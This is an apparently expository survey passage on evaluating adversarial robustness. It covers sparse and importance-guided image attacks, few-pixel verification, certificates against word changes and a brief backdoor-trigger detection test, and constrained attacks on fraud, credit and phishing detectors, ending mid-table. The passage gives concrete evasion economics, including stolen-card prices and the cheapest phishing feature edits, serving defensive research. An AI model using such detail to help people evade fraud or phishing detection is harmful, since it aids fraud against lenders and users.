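Shirian and Vadaei (2026) ran a much better controlled experiment in *Don't Waste the Noise*. Every attack could change every pixel, but the average change across all colour values could be at most 4/255 of the brightness range, and each pixel had its own cap of around 12/255. An attacker could therefore push about a third of the values to their caps, and had to choose which ones.

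Their method computes the gradient of the correct class's score once, on the unchanged image, and turns it into an importance map M with an average of 1. During the attack it adds a reward proportional to

Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

so changes to pixels of above-average importance earn a bonus and changes elsewhere incur a penalty. The region itself stays the same. The baselines were two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and PMA, which targets the gap between class probabilities. All had the same images, limits and number of steps. The ten networks had all been trained to resist attacks, and the table shows the average share of correctly classified images that each attack broke.

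| Dataset | Strongest baseline | Steered attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.37% | 20.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.15% | 33.76% |
| ImageNet | 31.63% | 44.45% |

The steered attack did better on all ten networks, by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points. Shirian and Vadaei replaced the map on one network per dataset to find out how much of the gain came from the ranking.

| Importance map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
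|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Gradient | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A random map gave 31% to 43% of the full improvement, so a good part of the benefit came from distributing the budget unevenly, regardless of which pixels got more. Without the random map, all of the improvement would have looked like evidence for the ranking.

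These results don't support freezing the low-ranked pixels. On average, even the steered attack put 72% to 80% of its total change outside the most important tenth of the image. On CIFAR-10, a stronger reward concentrated the change further but eventually lowered the attack's success rate from a peak of 20.6% to 14.7%.

The steered attack also missed many failures. L1-APGD, an attack designed for shared budgets, uses no fixed map and adjusts how concentrated its changes are as it runs. Shirian and Vadaei adapted it to the same limits and tested it on one network per dataset. It broke 32.55% of CIFAR-10 images, 49.19% of CIFAR-100 images and 69.00% of ImageNet images, compared with 17.98%, 32.53% and 36.00% for the steered attack. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the choice of pixels may not explain the whole gap. FMN, another attack without a fixed map, broke more images than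 the steered attack on both CIFAR datasets but only 16.50% on ImageNet.

Another test shows the same weakness. Removing the caps on individual pixels lowered the steered attack's measured success rate on CIFAR-10 from 19.6% to 18.3%, even though it cannot lower the true rate.

### Attacks that choose their own features

Sparse attacks try to change as few features as possible and choose those features during the attack. *Sparse-RS* (2020) does this by random search. It proposes a random change to the current perturbation, keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error, and otherwise tries again. It needs no gradients and can handle complicated constraints on the perturbation, as long as it can generate proposals that satisfy them.

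Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use gradients instead. The difficulty is that the number of changed features jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. They replace it with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

The attack counts a change of 0.5 as 0.996 of a feature and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. It first looks for a misclassification, then tries to lower the count while keeping the image misclassified. After each step, it resets any change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image is misclassified, which resets more changes, and falls when the model classifies the image correctly again.

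Across 18 networks, σ-zero succeeded more often than the competing sparse attacks, changed fewer features and ran faster. Cinà and colleagues tried to keep the computational effort equal by giving Sparse-RS 2,000 steps for every 1,000 of σ-zero's, because Sparse-RS never computes gradients.

Neither method is certain to find the worst k features. For the lender that accepts either good income or good savings, the gradients for both features are zero, so σ-zero would have no direction to move in, but a random search that happened to lower both features at once would succeed. Using both kinds of attack is therefore safer than relying on one alone.

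### Controls for a top-k test

A top-k attack can miss the k features that would harm the model most when perturbed, so its success rate means little by itself. A fair test makes the following comparisons on the same model and inputs.

- **Equal budget.** Every attack gets the same norm, the same limits and similar computing time. If a sparse attack may set a pixel to any value, the top-k attack must be able to do so too.
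- **Random k.** The tester attacks several random sets of k features. If they do as well as the top k, the ranking has added nothing.
- **Optimised k.** An attack such as σ-zero or Sparse-RS picks its own k features. Any extra failures it finds are ones that the ranking missed.
- **All features.** The same kind of attack may change everything within the budget. The gap to the top-k score is what the restriction hides.

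A successful top-k attack on an input also counts as a success for the optimised-k and all-features attackers, so the tester should record that input as broken for them even if their own searches missed the attack. Many such corrections suggest that the broader search is weak.

The four studies of importance-guided attacks compare as follows.

| Study | Low-ranked features frozen? | Equal budget | Random control | Optimised choice | All features |
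|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Yes | Same range of budgets for each n | No | No | Yes, in fixed directions |
| Kazoom and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Other papers' figures only |
| Mollard and colleagues | Yes, below a threshold | No, set by eye | No | No | Yes, at a different strength |
| Shirian and Vadaei | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on three networks | Yes |

None of these studies measures how many failures a top-k restriction hides. The only one with all the controls froze no features, and the two that froze features did not compare their selection with a random or an optimised one. However, the success of L1-APGD suggests that a fixed ranking is a poor substitute for selecting features during the attack.

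### Proofs that cover every set of k pixels

Even a good sparse attack can only show that failures exist. Proving that no set of k pixels can change the decision is harder, because an image of 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces the work by checking larger groups, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one of them. For example, four pixels contain six pairs, but three groups of three cover all six. If no change to the pixels in a group can alter the network's decision, then no change to any pair in that group can alter it either.

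*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a more flexible way to divide the problem. Its verifier can require, for example, that at least two of the five changed pixels lie in a particular group. For each case, it computes a linear lower bound on the correct class's lead. Because the bound is linear, the verifier only has to add up the largest pixel effects that the case allows. If the bound stays above zero, the case is safe; otherwise, the verifier splits it into smaller cases. This is also a top-k ranking, but it ranks pixels by their effect on a proven bound, so it cannot miss a worse set.

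Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero on most of their networks to set aside images with a known attack. The verifier proved 99.8% of the remaining cases safe against changes to any three pixels, 86.6% against changes to any five, and 57% against changes to any six. With up to 30 minutes per case, it proved 641 of the 740 five-pixel cases safe. On the same cases, the 2024 method proved 100 and a later version of that method proved 375.

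An attack and a verifier together can bound the worst-k score. One small network classified all 100 test digits correctly. Attacks caused errors on 43 of them by changing five pixels or fewer, and the verifier proved 52 safe from any such change, which left five undecided. The network's robust accuracy against the worst five pixels is therefore between 52% and 57% on those images, and a top-5 test of the same images could not correctly report less than 52%, whatever ranking it used. For another network, at six pixels, the range is much wider, from 13% to 59%. The networks are also small by current standards. The only one for colour photographs had 4,852 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested it on ten images, against changes to three pixels.

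### Certificates from random subsets of features

Larger models can get a similar guarantee if the tester changes how the models make predictions. In the random subspace method, a model classifies many random subsets of an input's features, with the rest hidden, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. An attacker who changes a word can affect only the answers from subsets that include that word.

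Suppose a text has 100 words and each vote uses 20 of them. Any one word appears in 20% of the possible subsets, at least one of any two words appears in 36%, and at least one of any three appears in 49%. If the winning label has 90% of the votes and its rival has 10%, an attacker needs to switch 40% of the votes to tie them. Changing three words might switch that many, but changing two cannot, so the prediction is certified against any change to any two words.

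This calculation does not rank the words. Each subset is equally likely to be drawn, so the share of votes an attacker can affect depends only on how many words change. A top-k test is informative about the worst case only if it picks the right words, while this certificate covers every choice of words. In practice the tester samples the subsets, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

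*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) uses the same votes to rank the words. A word's score is proportional to the share of votes for the predicted label among the subsets that contain that word. Scoring takes almost no extra computation, because the votes already exist.

Their theorem applies when an attacker changes the predicted label by changing at most T words of their choice. It gives a minimum number of those changed words that must appear among the e top-ranked words of the altered text. To change the label, the attacker has to gain votes for the new one, which is possible only in subsets that contain a changed word. Gaining these votes tends to raise the scores of the changed words, which makes it hard to keep them out of the top ranks. The guaranteed number can be zero, and the guaranteed share of changed words falls as T grows and rises as e grows.

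This certifies detection, but not that the prediction will stay the same. It is useful after an attack, when an investigator wants to know which words caused the error. Wang and Jia tested this on film reviews with a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants trigger words that the model has been trained to respond to. Their method's top five words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison probably favors their method, because they computed the Shapley values on the underlying model; doing so on the voting ensemble would have taken too much computation. Both guarantees also apply only to the ensemble, not to the underlying model when it processes the whole text at once.

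## Experiments that perturb only features the attacker controls

Testers of credit and fraud models often decide which features to perturb by asking who controls them, not how much the model relies on them. A borrower can rewrite the stated purpose of a loan, for example, but not the number of missed payments, which comes from a credit bureau.

A realistic attack has to meet two separate conditions. The attacker must be able to change the features being perturbed (capability), and the changed record must obey the rules of its domain, so that a real system would accept it (feasibility).

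| Change to a loan record | Does the borrower control the feature? | Is the record valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose goes from "wedding" to "home improvement" | Yes | Yes |
| Loan amount falls, monthly instalment stays the same | Yes | No |
| Missed payments fall from 3 to 0 | No | Yes |
| Missed payments fall from 3 to −1 | No | No |

### What an attack changes when nothing is off limits

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, counted how often ordinary attacks alter features that nobody should be able to change. They ran DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the model as linear, on a neural network trained on Adult, a dataset for predicting income. DeepFool changed race in 648 of the 6,513 records it produced, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 17% and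 32% of the records contained changes that a real applicant could not make.

Three other attacks, including PGD, changed none of these features, though He and colleagues point out that the attacks are not designed to protect them. The features stayed the same because they are categories, and the attacks could not switch any category. The usual one-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. PGD's L-infinity budget let it change each column by at most 0.3, so a married person's "married" column could fall to 0.7 and "divorced" could rise to 0.3, which still leaves "married" as the largest.

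DeepFool also produced records that could not exist. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, it turned an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age group at "Greater than 45". It also changed the person's race, so the record fails on both capability and feasibility. In another case, it changed an 83-year-old's age to 18 and correctly changed the age group to "Less than 25", but only by chance, because DeepFool has no rule linking the two columns.

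### The four protocols of FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how each condition affects a robustness score. It uses four public datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Records | Columns after encoding | Frauds or defaults | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card fraud | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | None |
| IEEE-CIS | Online card fraud | 590,540 | 537 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
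| Lending Club | Loan default | 1,340,968 | 188 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid loan term |
| Sparkov | Simulated card fraud | 1,296,675 | 75 | 0.6% | Valid categories, value ranges |

The researchers sampled a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that sample for testing. The Lending Club test set has about 26,800 records, but the CCFD test set contains only about ten frauds, so the CCFD scores vary widely from run to run. CCFD serves as a control because most of its columns are anonymous mixtures of the original ones, and no rule about their meaning can apply.

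The benchmark evaluates the same model, budget and data under four protocols.

- **A** lets the attack change any column and doesn't check the result.
- **B** takes the records from A and discards the invalid ones.
- **C1** lets the attack change any column but repairs the record after every step.
- **C2** adds a mutability mask to C1, so that only columns the attacker controls can change.

Each step of C2 is the masked PGD update described earlier, followed by the repair. On Lending Club, the repair recomputes the instalment. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the largest entry in each block of category columns to 1 and the others to 0. The researchers write the mask for the original columns and extend it to the encoded ones, so if an attacker controls the card type, the attack can change every encoded card-type column.

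PR-AUC doesn't measure whether the attacked records are valid, so Zeng and colleagues also count valid flips, which are records that satisfy every rule and whose predicted class changes. The total includes flips in both directions, so an honest payment that the model now flags counts as much as a fraud it now misses, although only the missed fraud profits the attacker.

The table shows the results for the neural network under CAPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. The attack used ten steps and a budget of 0.1. Counts are averages over three runs.

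| Dataset | Protocol | PR-AUC | Valid flips | Share of flips that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (clean 0.433) | A | 0.075 | 0.0 | 0% |
| | B | 0.433 | 0.0 | – |
| | C1 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 47.4% |
| | C2 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Lending Club (clean 0.308) | A | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| | B | 0.306 | 3.7 | 100% |
| | C1 | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 73.2% |
| | C2 | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 100% |
| Sparkov (clean 0.626) | A | 0.005 | 0.0 | 0% |
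| | B | 0.626 | 0.0 | – |
| | C1 | 0.440 | 17.0 | 100% |
| | C2 | 0.501 | 13.0 | 100% |

Under protocol B, all three networks look almost unaffected because the attack did not enforce the rules, so filtering discarded nearly all its successes. When the attack repaired its records as it ran, it found 2,071 valid flips on Lending Club, compared with 3.7 after filtering.

Filtering out invalid records after an attack therefore measures how often that attack happens to produce valid ones. On the same Lending Club network, only 0.1% of CAPGD's unrestricted records were valid, compared with 38.9% for Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

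On IEEE-CIS, where the mask brings PR-AUC back almost to its clean level, it also cut the valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3.

### Why freezing features raised the count

On Lending Club, the mask had the opposite effect. C2 found more valid flips than C1 (2,832.3 versus 2,071.0), even though it could change fewer columns. Shrinking the set of allowed changes cannot increase the number of records that a perfect attacker can flip, so the increase must come from the attack.

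Invalid flips explain this result. Dividing C1's valid flips by their share of all its flips gives a total of about 2,071.0 / 0.732 ≈ 2,829, almost exactly as many as C2, but more than a quarter of them were invalid. The Lending Club repair mainly fixes the instalment, but the rules also cover other relationships. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. C1 was free to change both numbers and could easily break this rule. The mask freezes bureau records, which probably include both numbers, and so would prevent this.

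The number of valid flips thus depends on both how weak the model is and how well the attack stays within the rules. C1's true count must be at least 2,832. On IEEE-CIS, the same division gives about 198 flips of any kind for C1 and 4.3 for C2, so there the mask reduced the total number of flips, not just the number of invalid records.

### Stronger attacks in the same region

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) introduced CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and tested five kinds of neural network on data with known rules. For Lending Club, they froze 19 features that the lender controls and enforced ten relationships between features. They attacked only loans that the model had correctly rejected, which fits a borrower's aims better than counting changed predictions in both directions. They treated any invalid record as a failed attack.

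An older attack, CPGD, subtracts a penalty from its objective whenever a record breaks one of the rules. CAPGD adds momentum, a step size that halves when progress stalls, a second start from a random point, and a repair after each step. The full method, CAA, runs CAPGD, then tries a slower evolutionary search, MOEVA, on the records where CAPGD fails. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, on Lending Club with an L2 budget of 0.5.

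| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

A tester who used only CPGD would have reported that borrowers could not fool any of these models. The allowed perturbations were the same for every attack, and the attacks differed only in how well they searched them.

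CAPGD can also miss attacks that exist. One botnet-detection dataset has 756 features, 432 of which an attacker can change, and 360 rules that valid records must satisfy. On this dataset, CAPGD found no attacks on any of the five networks, but the evolutionary search cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. When Simonetto and colleagues ran that search for ten times as many rounds, two more networks fell to zero. Rules can break up the space of valid records so badly that following the gradient fails to find an attack. A good score in a heavily constrained region is therefore especially suspect if it comes from a gradient attack alone.

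Some of their results also show that CAA isn't finding the worst case. When they raised the L2 budget on Lending Club from 1 to 5, STG's measured robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so at a budget of 5 it is at most 38.5%.

TabularBench, a public benchmark with a leaderboard, applies constrained attacks like these to neural networks for tabular data. Zeng and colleagues describe it as the general-purpose benchmark most similar to FraudBench, but note that it isn't designed around rare frauds, limits on what the attacker controls, or the decision-tree models that many lenders and payment firms use.

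### Rankings that change with the protocol

The protocol can also change which model a firm would buy. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on the neural network, on XGBoost (a widely used decision-tree method), and on an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. Each cell gives PR-AUC under protocol A, then under B.

| Dataset | Network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
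|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109, 0.432 | 0.037, 0.548 | 0.063, 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121, 0.305 | 0.179, 0.360 | 0.139, 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003, 0.625 | 0.109, 0.678 | 0.074, 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the network ranks first of the three models under A and last under B, while XGBoost moves from last to first. On Lending Club, the ensemble narrowly overtakes XGBoost. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first and the other two swap places. The order on CCFD doesn't change, as expected for a dataset without rules.

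Neither A's ranking nor B's is a good guide to what a real fraudster could do. A includes impossible records, and B probably ranks the models much as they would rank without an attack, since the network's 0.432 on IEEE-CIS is almost its clean score. B put the ensemble well ahead, but in a separate comparison of defences that used C2, the ensemble scored only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS, while the network scored 0.412.

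That 0.030 is also lower than the 0.063 that Square Attack reached when it could change every column. Every perturbation allowed under C2 is also allowed under A, so Square Attack seems to have missed many of the effective perturbations available to it. Adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data, raised the network's PR-AUC under C2 on Lending Club from 0.105 to 0.316.

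A gentler form of filtering keeps implausible records but gives them less weight. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a tool that runs attacks with and without a final step that rounds whole numbers and restores valid categories. It then sets a threshold distance T for each dataset. If a record lies a distance x beyond the threshold, for x up to T, its weight is

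1 − 0.9x/T

so a record at one and a half times the threshold counts for 0.55 and one at twice the threshold for 0.1. Each invalid category adds a tenth of T to the distance, but only once the record is already past the threshold. A record that is half Visa and half Mastercard can therefore count in full if it is close enough to the original. Down-weighting also shares the main weakness of protocol B, because a low score may only mean that the attack was bad at producing plausible records.

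In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Their main image attacks can change any pixel within the budget. For tables of census, bank-marketing and phishing data, they use CaFA, a cost-aware attack that keeps records valid. They conclude from both sets of experiments that kernel machines are naturally more robust, but "robust" means resistant to any small change for the images and to small valid changes for the tables.

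### Putting a price on each feature

A small L-infinity budget poorly models an attacker who changes a category. Under FraudBench's budget of 0.1, if a transaction uses a Visa card, the Visa column can't fall below 0.9 and no other card's column can rise above 0.1, so the repair step always restores "Visa". C1 and C2 therefore freeze every category they repair, even one that a fraudster controls. This may be why repair alone raised PR-AUC on Sparkov from 0.005 to 0.440.

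*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) limits the attacker with a dollar budget instead of a norm. Each feature change has a price, and the sum of the prices must stay within the budget. A mask is the special case in which some features are free to change and the others are infinitely expensive.

In the IEEE-CIS experiment, the attacker could change three categorical features. The assumed prices were $0.10 for a new device type, $0.20 for a new email domain, and $20 for a new type of payment card, roughly what a card costs on darknet markets. An attacker with $10 can't afford the card, so they can spend at most $0.30 on the other two changes. That was enough to change the decision on 45.3% of correctly classified transactions, averaged over three models. With $30, which covers all three changes, the figure was 56.6%.

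These results look very different from the 4.3 valid flips that FraudBench found on the same dataset, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the models, the columns and the way of counting differ. Still, none of the changes that Kireev and colleagues tested would fit within FraudBench's budget, because switching completely from one category to another moves two columns by 1 each. The score of 0.412 under C2 is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform against a fraudster who buys another card.

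An experiment can also set prices for changing features that a mask would normally freeze. Kireev and colleagues allowed changes to 28 of the 33 features in a dataset of home-loan applications.

| Change | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| Day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Income | $1 for each extra dollar |
| Phone details | $10 |
| Car ownership, through a temporary transfer | $100 |
| Education, through a fake diploma | $1,000 |
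| External credit score | $10,000 for each step |

The price of a credit score comes from piggybacking, in which someone with an excellent rating agrees, for a fee, to share their credit with the buyer. The model assumes that each deal closes half the gap between the buyer's score and the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

$10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′))

so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000 and going from 0.5 to 0.875 costs $20,000. The researchers offer these prices as illustrations, and a real tester would have to estimate them. It is enough to know a lower limit on each price, since a model that withstands an attacker who pays less also withstands one who pays more.

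A fixed budget doesn't account for what the attacker stands to gain. Few fraudsters would spend $20 on a card to make a $15 purchase, but many would to make a $2,000 purchase. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin τ. If the attack doesn't change the gain, each record's budget is its gain minus τ.

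The effect of requiring an attack to at least pay for itself depends on the dataset. For Twitter bot detection, the gain was the account's number of followers. Attacks with a budget of $1,000 succeeded on 80.2% of accounts, but only 21.6% had a successful attack that met the requirement. On IEEE-CIS, the requirement made almost no difference, and 56.2% of transactions still had a profitable attack.

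Their search tries one change at a time and picks the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. The attacks it finds usually cost the same as those from a slower search that always finds the cheapest successful attack, but on average they cost 80% more, and on a few records more than 100 times as much. The cost it finds is therefore an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, like any other distance found by an attack.

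Kireev and colleagues also trained each model with all the changeable features set to zero. This attacker cannot affect such a model, so comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained on all the features shows how much accuracy depends on the features the attacker can change.

| Dataset | All features | Changeable features zeroed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |
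| IEEE-CIS | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| Home loans | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |

The Twitter model gained almost no accuracy from the features that made it easy to attack, so its owner could drop them. On the home loans, removing the changeable features eliminates about 70% of the model's advantage over guessing, so the lender has to choose between accuracy and safety. Comparing accuracy with and without these features requires no attack and would be an easy first step before any test of a user-selected region.

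### Columns computed from other columns

Kireev and colleagues kept their problem simple by avoiding features that depend on each other. Most financial data includes columns calculated from others, and a mask can't simply mark these as free or frozen.

The Lending Club instalment is a small example. For a loan L over t months at a monthly interest rate r, it is

L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If the borrower asks for $9,000 instead, the instalment should be $298.93. A mask that lets the attack change the loan amount but not the instalment leaves $332.14 in the record, which no lender would have calculated for the smaller loan. Freezing the loan amount as well would keep the record valid, but it would also rule out an attack that any borrower can carry out. If the attack can change both columns independently, it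 will almost never produce a matching pair.

The repair step avoids all three problems. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD without it to measure its effect. On the Lending Club dataset, TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4% and VIME's from 2.6% to 17.9%, so leaving out the repair would have made both models look far more robust than they are. On the other three datasets, the repair made practically no difference.

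Fraud detectors have many more computed columns. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) uses card payments from a real payment network, for which experts had designed about 250 columns. Many summarise a history, such as the number of payments a card has made in the past 24 hours. A fraudster can't edit that number directly, but can reset it to 1 by switching to another stolen card. A test that froze the count would give the new card the old card's history.

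Letting the attack change the count is no better, because it could then raise the count from 5 to 12. That would be possible only if several other payments had happened at different times, and moving those payments would change the histories of still more records.

In a method they call attack propagation, Melo and colleagues perturbed only the raw fields, such as the amount, time, location and card, and then worked out what every computed column would become. Some updates are exact. If a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of $100, and the fraudster cuts that payment to $50, the new total is $1,150. Changes of time are harder to handle because different payments then fall within the window. For busy merchants, they looked up the average value at the new time, and for histories with few payments, they trained a model to predict the new value. They dropped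 the columns they could not predict well, which did not significantly reduce the detector's performance.

They also gave each raw change a cost based on interviews with fraud experts, scaled so that making every change as large as possible costs 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details the same | 33 |
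| Completely new card | 49 |

Even a random search over these changes succeeded for 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the budget. The success rate jumped when the budget first allowed a new card number, and again when it first allowed a completely new card. Both changes work partly by resetting the card's history, so a mask that froze the computed columns would have weakened two of the most effective attacks in the test.

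The detector's performance fell by about 30% under moderate attacks and to the level of random guessing under the most aggressive ones. Adversarial training with propagated attacks prevented most of this loss but lowered performance on unattacked payments by 4% to 7%. Some of the recalculated histories are estimates, so a few of the successful attacks may not match any sequence of payments a fraudster could make.

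## Measuring how few features successful attacks use

With a mutability mask, the tester of a fraud model decides before the test which features an attack can change. If the tester freezes the wrong feature, the result won't show the mistake. The tester can instead let every feature change with a stated penalty, find the successful attack with the lowest total penalty, and count the features it changed. The test then determines the attack surface, although the result still depends on the penalties.

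The simplest measure counts every changed feature equally. Shirazi, Bezawada and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sampling Attacks Against Phishing Detection*, altered the features of phishing websites from four public datasets. The share of sites that the detectors caught fell to 70% when one feature changed and to zero when four did. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) describes an earlier attack that needed to change only three to five features, on average, to evade Google's phishing page filter.

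Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, used an exact search to find the smallest successful attack. They represented each possible version of a Twitter account as a point in a graph, linked these points by permitted changes, and found the shortest path from a bot to an account that the model accepts as human. Bots needed 2.2 changes on average. Most changes moved one number, such as the tweet count, into the next of 20 bands, so several changes could affect the same feature. Treating the features as continuous would have underestimated the size of the smallest successful attack by a factor of up to 26.

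### The phishing study

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, combine exact search with unequal costs, then measure how much the attacks concentrate on a few features. They use the *Phishing Websites* dataset (Mohammad and McCluskey, 2015), which describes 11,055 sites by 30 features. Each feature is −1 if it looks suspicious, 0 if neutral and 1 if legitimate.

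They trained a logistic regression and three models built from decision trees (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost) on three quarters of the sites. From the remaining quarter, they sampled 300 phishing sites that all four models had detected.

The attacker can change any feature, but only upward, toward the legitimate value. The cost of a change reflects how long it takes. A cost of 1 means a phisher can make the change within a day, and a cost of 4 means it takes several weeks, longer than nearly all phishing campaigns last.

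| Feature group | Examples | One step up | From −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where the page's links lead, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | Length of domain registration, Google indexing | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of domain, web traffic | 4 | 8 |

A second, strict schedule has the same costs except that no attacker can raise an infrastructure feature to 1 at any price.

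The search keeps a list of altered versions of the site, sorted by total cost. It takes the lowest-cost version and runs the model on it. If the model still detects phishing, the search adds every version one more edit away and repeats. Since it checks versions in order of cost, the first one the model misses has the lowest possible cost. The search stops at a total cost of 18. Within that limit it finds the exact minimum cost, while PGD gives only an upper bound.

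Allagan and colleagues summarise the results with three main measures.

- The minimal evasion cost (MEC) of a site is the cost of its cheapest successful attack. It is the restricted distance r for all features, with prices in place of a norm.
- The survival rate S(B) is the share of detected sites whose MEC is greater than a budget B.
- The robustness concentration index (RCI) for k features is the share of all edits, across the cheapest attacks on every site, that fall on the k most-edited features.

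### A small example

Suppose a detector has two surface features, links and certificate, and one infrastructure feature, domain age. It accepts a site as legitimate if this score is above zero:

2 × links + 3 × certificate + 4 × age + 1.5

A phishing site has links at −1, certificate at 0 and age at −1, so its score is −4.5. The search proceeds as follows.

| Total cost | Edits | Score | Decision |
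|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −4.5 | Phishing |
| 1 | Links to 0 | −2.5 | Phishing |
| 1 | Certificate to 1 | −1.5 | Phishing |
| 2 | Links to 1 | −0.5 | Phishing |
| 2 | Links to 0, certificate to 1 | 0.5 | Legitimate |

The MEC is 2, and the attack that achieves it leaves domain age unchanged, even though age has the largest weight. A top-1 test that ranked features by weight would change only age, which would have to reach 1. The test would therefore give an MEC of 8, four times the true value.

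If attacks on two more sites each succeed with a single edit to the certificate, the three attacks contain four edits in total. Three of these are to the certificate, so the concentration index for one feature is 75%.

### Results on the full feature set

All 300 sites had a successful attack against every model. The table shows the results under the base costs.

| Model | Accuracy | Median MEC | Middle half of sites | Edits on the top three features |
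|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.927 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 0.950 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.953 | 2 | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 0.965 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

The most and least accurate models have the same median cost, but the models aren't equally robust. Costs are whole numbers, so the median can hide small differences. For the middle half of sites, the cost of evading detection is slightly higher against the random forest and XGBoost than against the logistic regression. On the three models for which the researchers report survival rates, 22% to 28% of sites were still detected with a budget of 2, and only 2% or 3% with a budget of 4.

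An attacker who doesn't know the model would have to find these edits by trial and error. Allagan and colleagues tried a simpler search limited to 50 queries, and survival at a budget of 2 rose by at most eight percentage points on the full feature set.

Under the strict costs, the top three features received between 78% and 98% of the edits. If the edits were spread evenly over 30 features, any three would receive 10%. For the gradient-boosted trees, the top three were the links, the certificate and the form handler, which records where the page sends the data that visitors type in. All three are surface features, to which the researchers assigned low costs, but that may not be why the attacks concentrate there.

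One of the paper's own checks quadrupled the surface costs, making a surface edit as expensive as an infrastructure edit and more expensive than a semi-domain one. The same three features still accounted for 82% of the edits, down from 89%. Low cost therefore can't explain most of this concentration. The model must also rely heavily on those features, which weakens the paper's conclusion that robustness depends on the economics of features and not on the model.

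### Removing features and restricting the attacker

A defender might respond by removing the features that are easy to attack from the model. This differs from forbidding the attacker to change them, although both leave the attacker with fewer features to use. Forbidding changes to those features leaves the model as it was, so the easiest successful attack can only stay the same or become harder. Removing them requires a new model, which may rely more on the remaining features, so attacks can become easier or harder.

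In the three-feature example, forbidding edits to the certificate raises the MEC from 2 to 5, because the attacker has to raise both links and age by one step. Suppose the defender instead removes the certificate, and retraining raises the weight on links from 2 to 5. The site's score is now −7.5, and moving links from −1 to 1 adds 10, so the MEC is still 2.

Allagan and colleagues trained some models on eight features, which lean toward infrastructure but include the certificate, and others on seven surface features. They then used strict costs to rule out some of the attacker's edits without changing the model. These are the results for XGBoost.

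| Features in the model | Infrastructure upgrades to 1 | Accuracy | Median MEC | Sites with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Allowed | 0.965 | 2 | 0% |
| All 30 | Forbidden | 0.965 | 2 | 0% |
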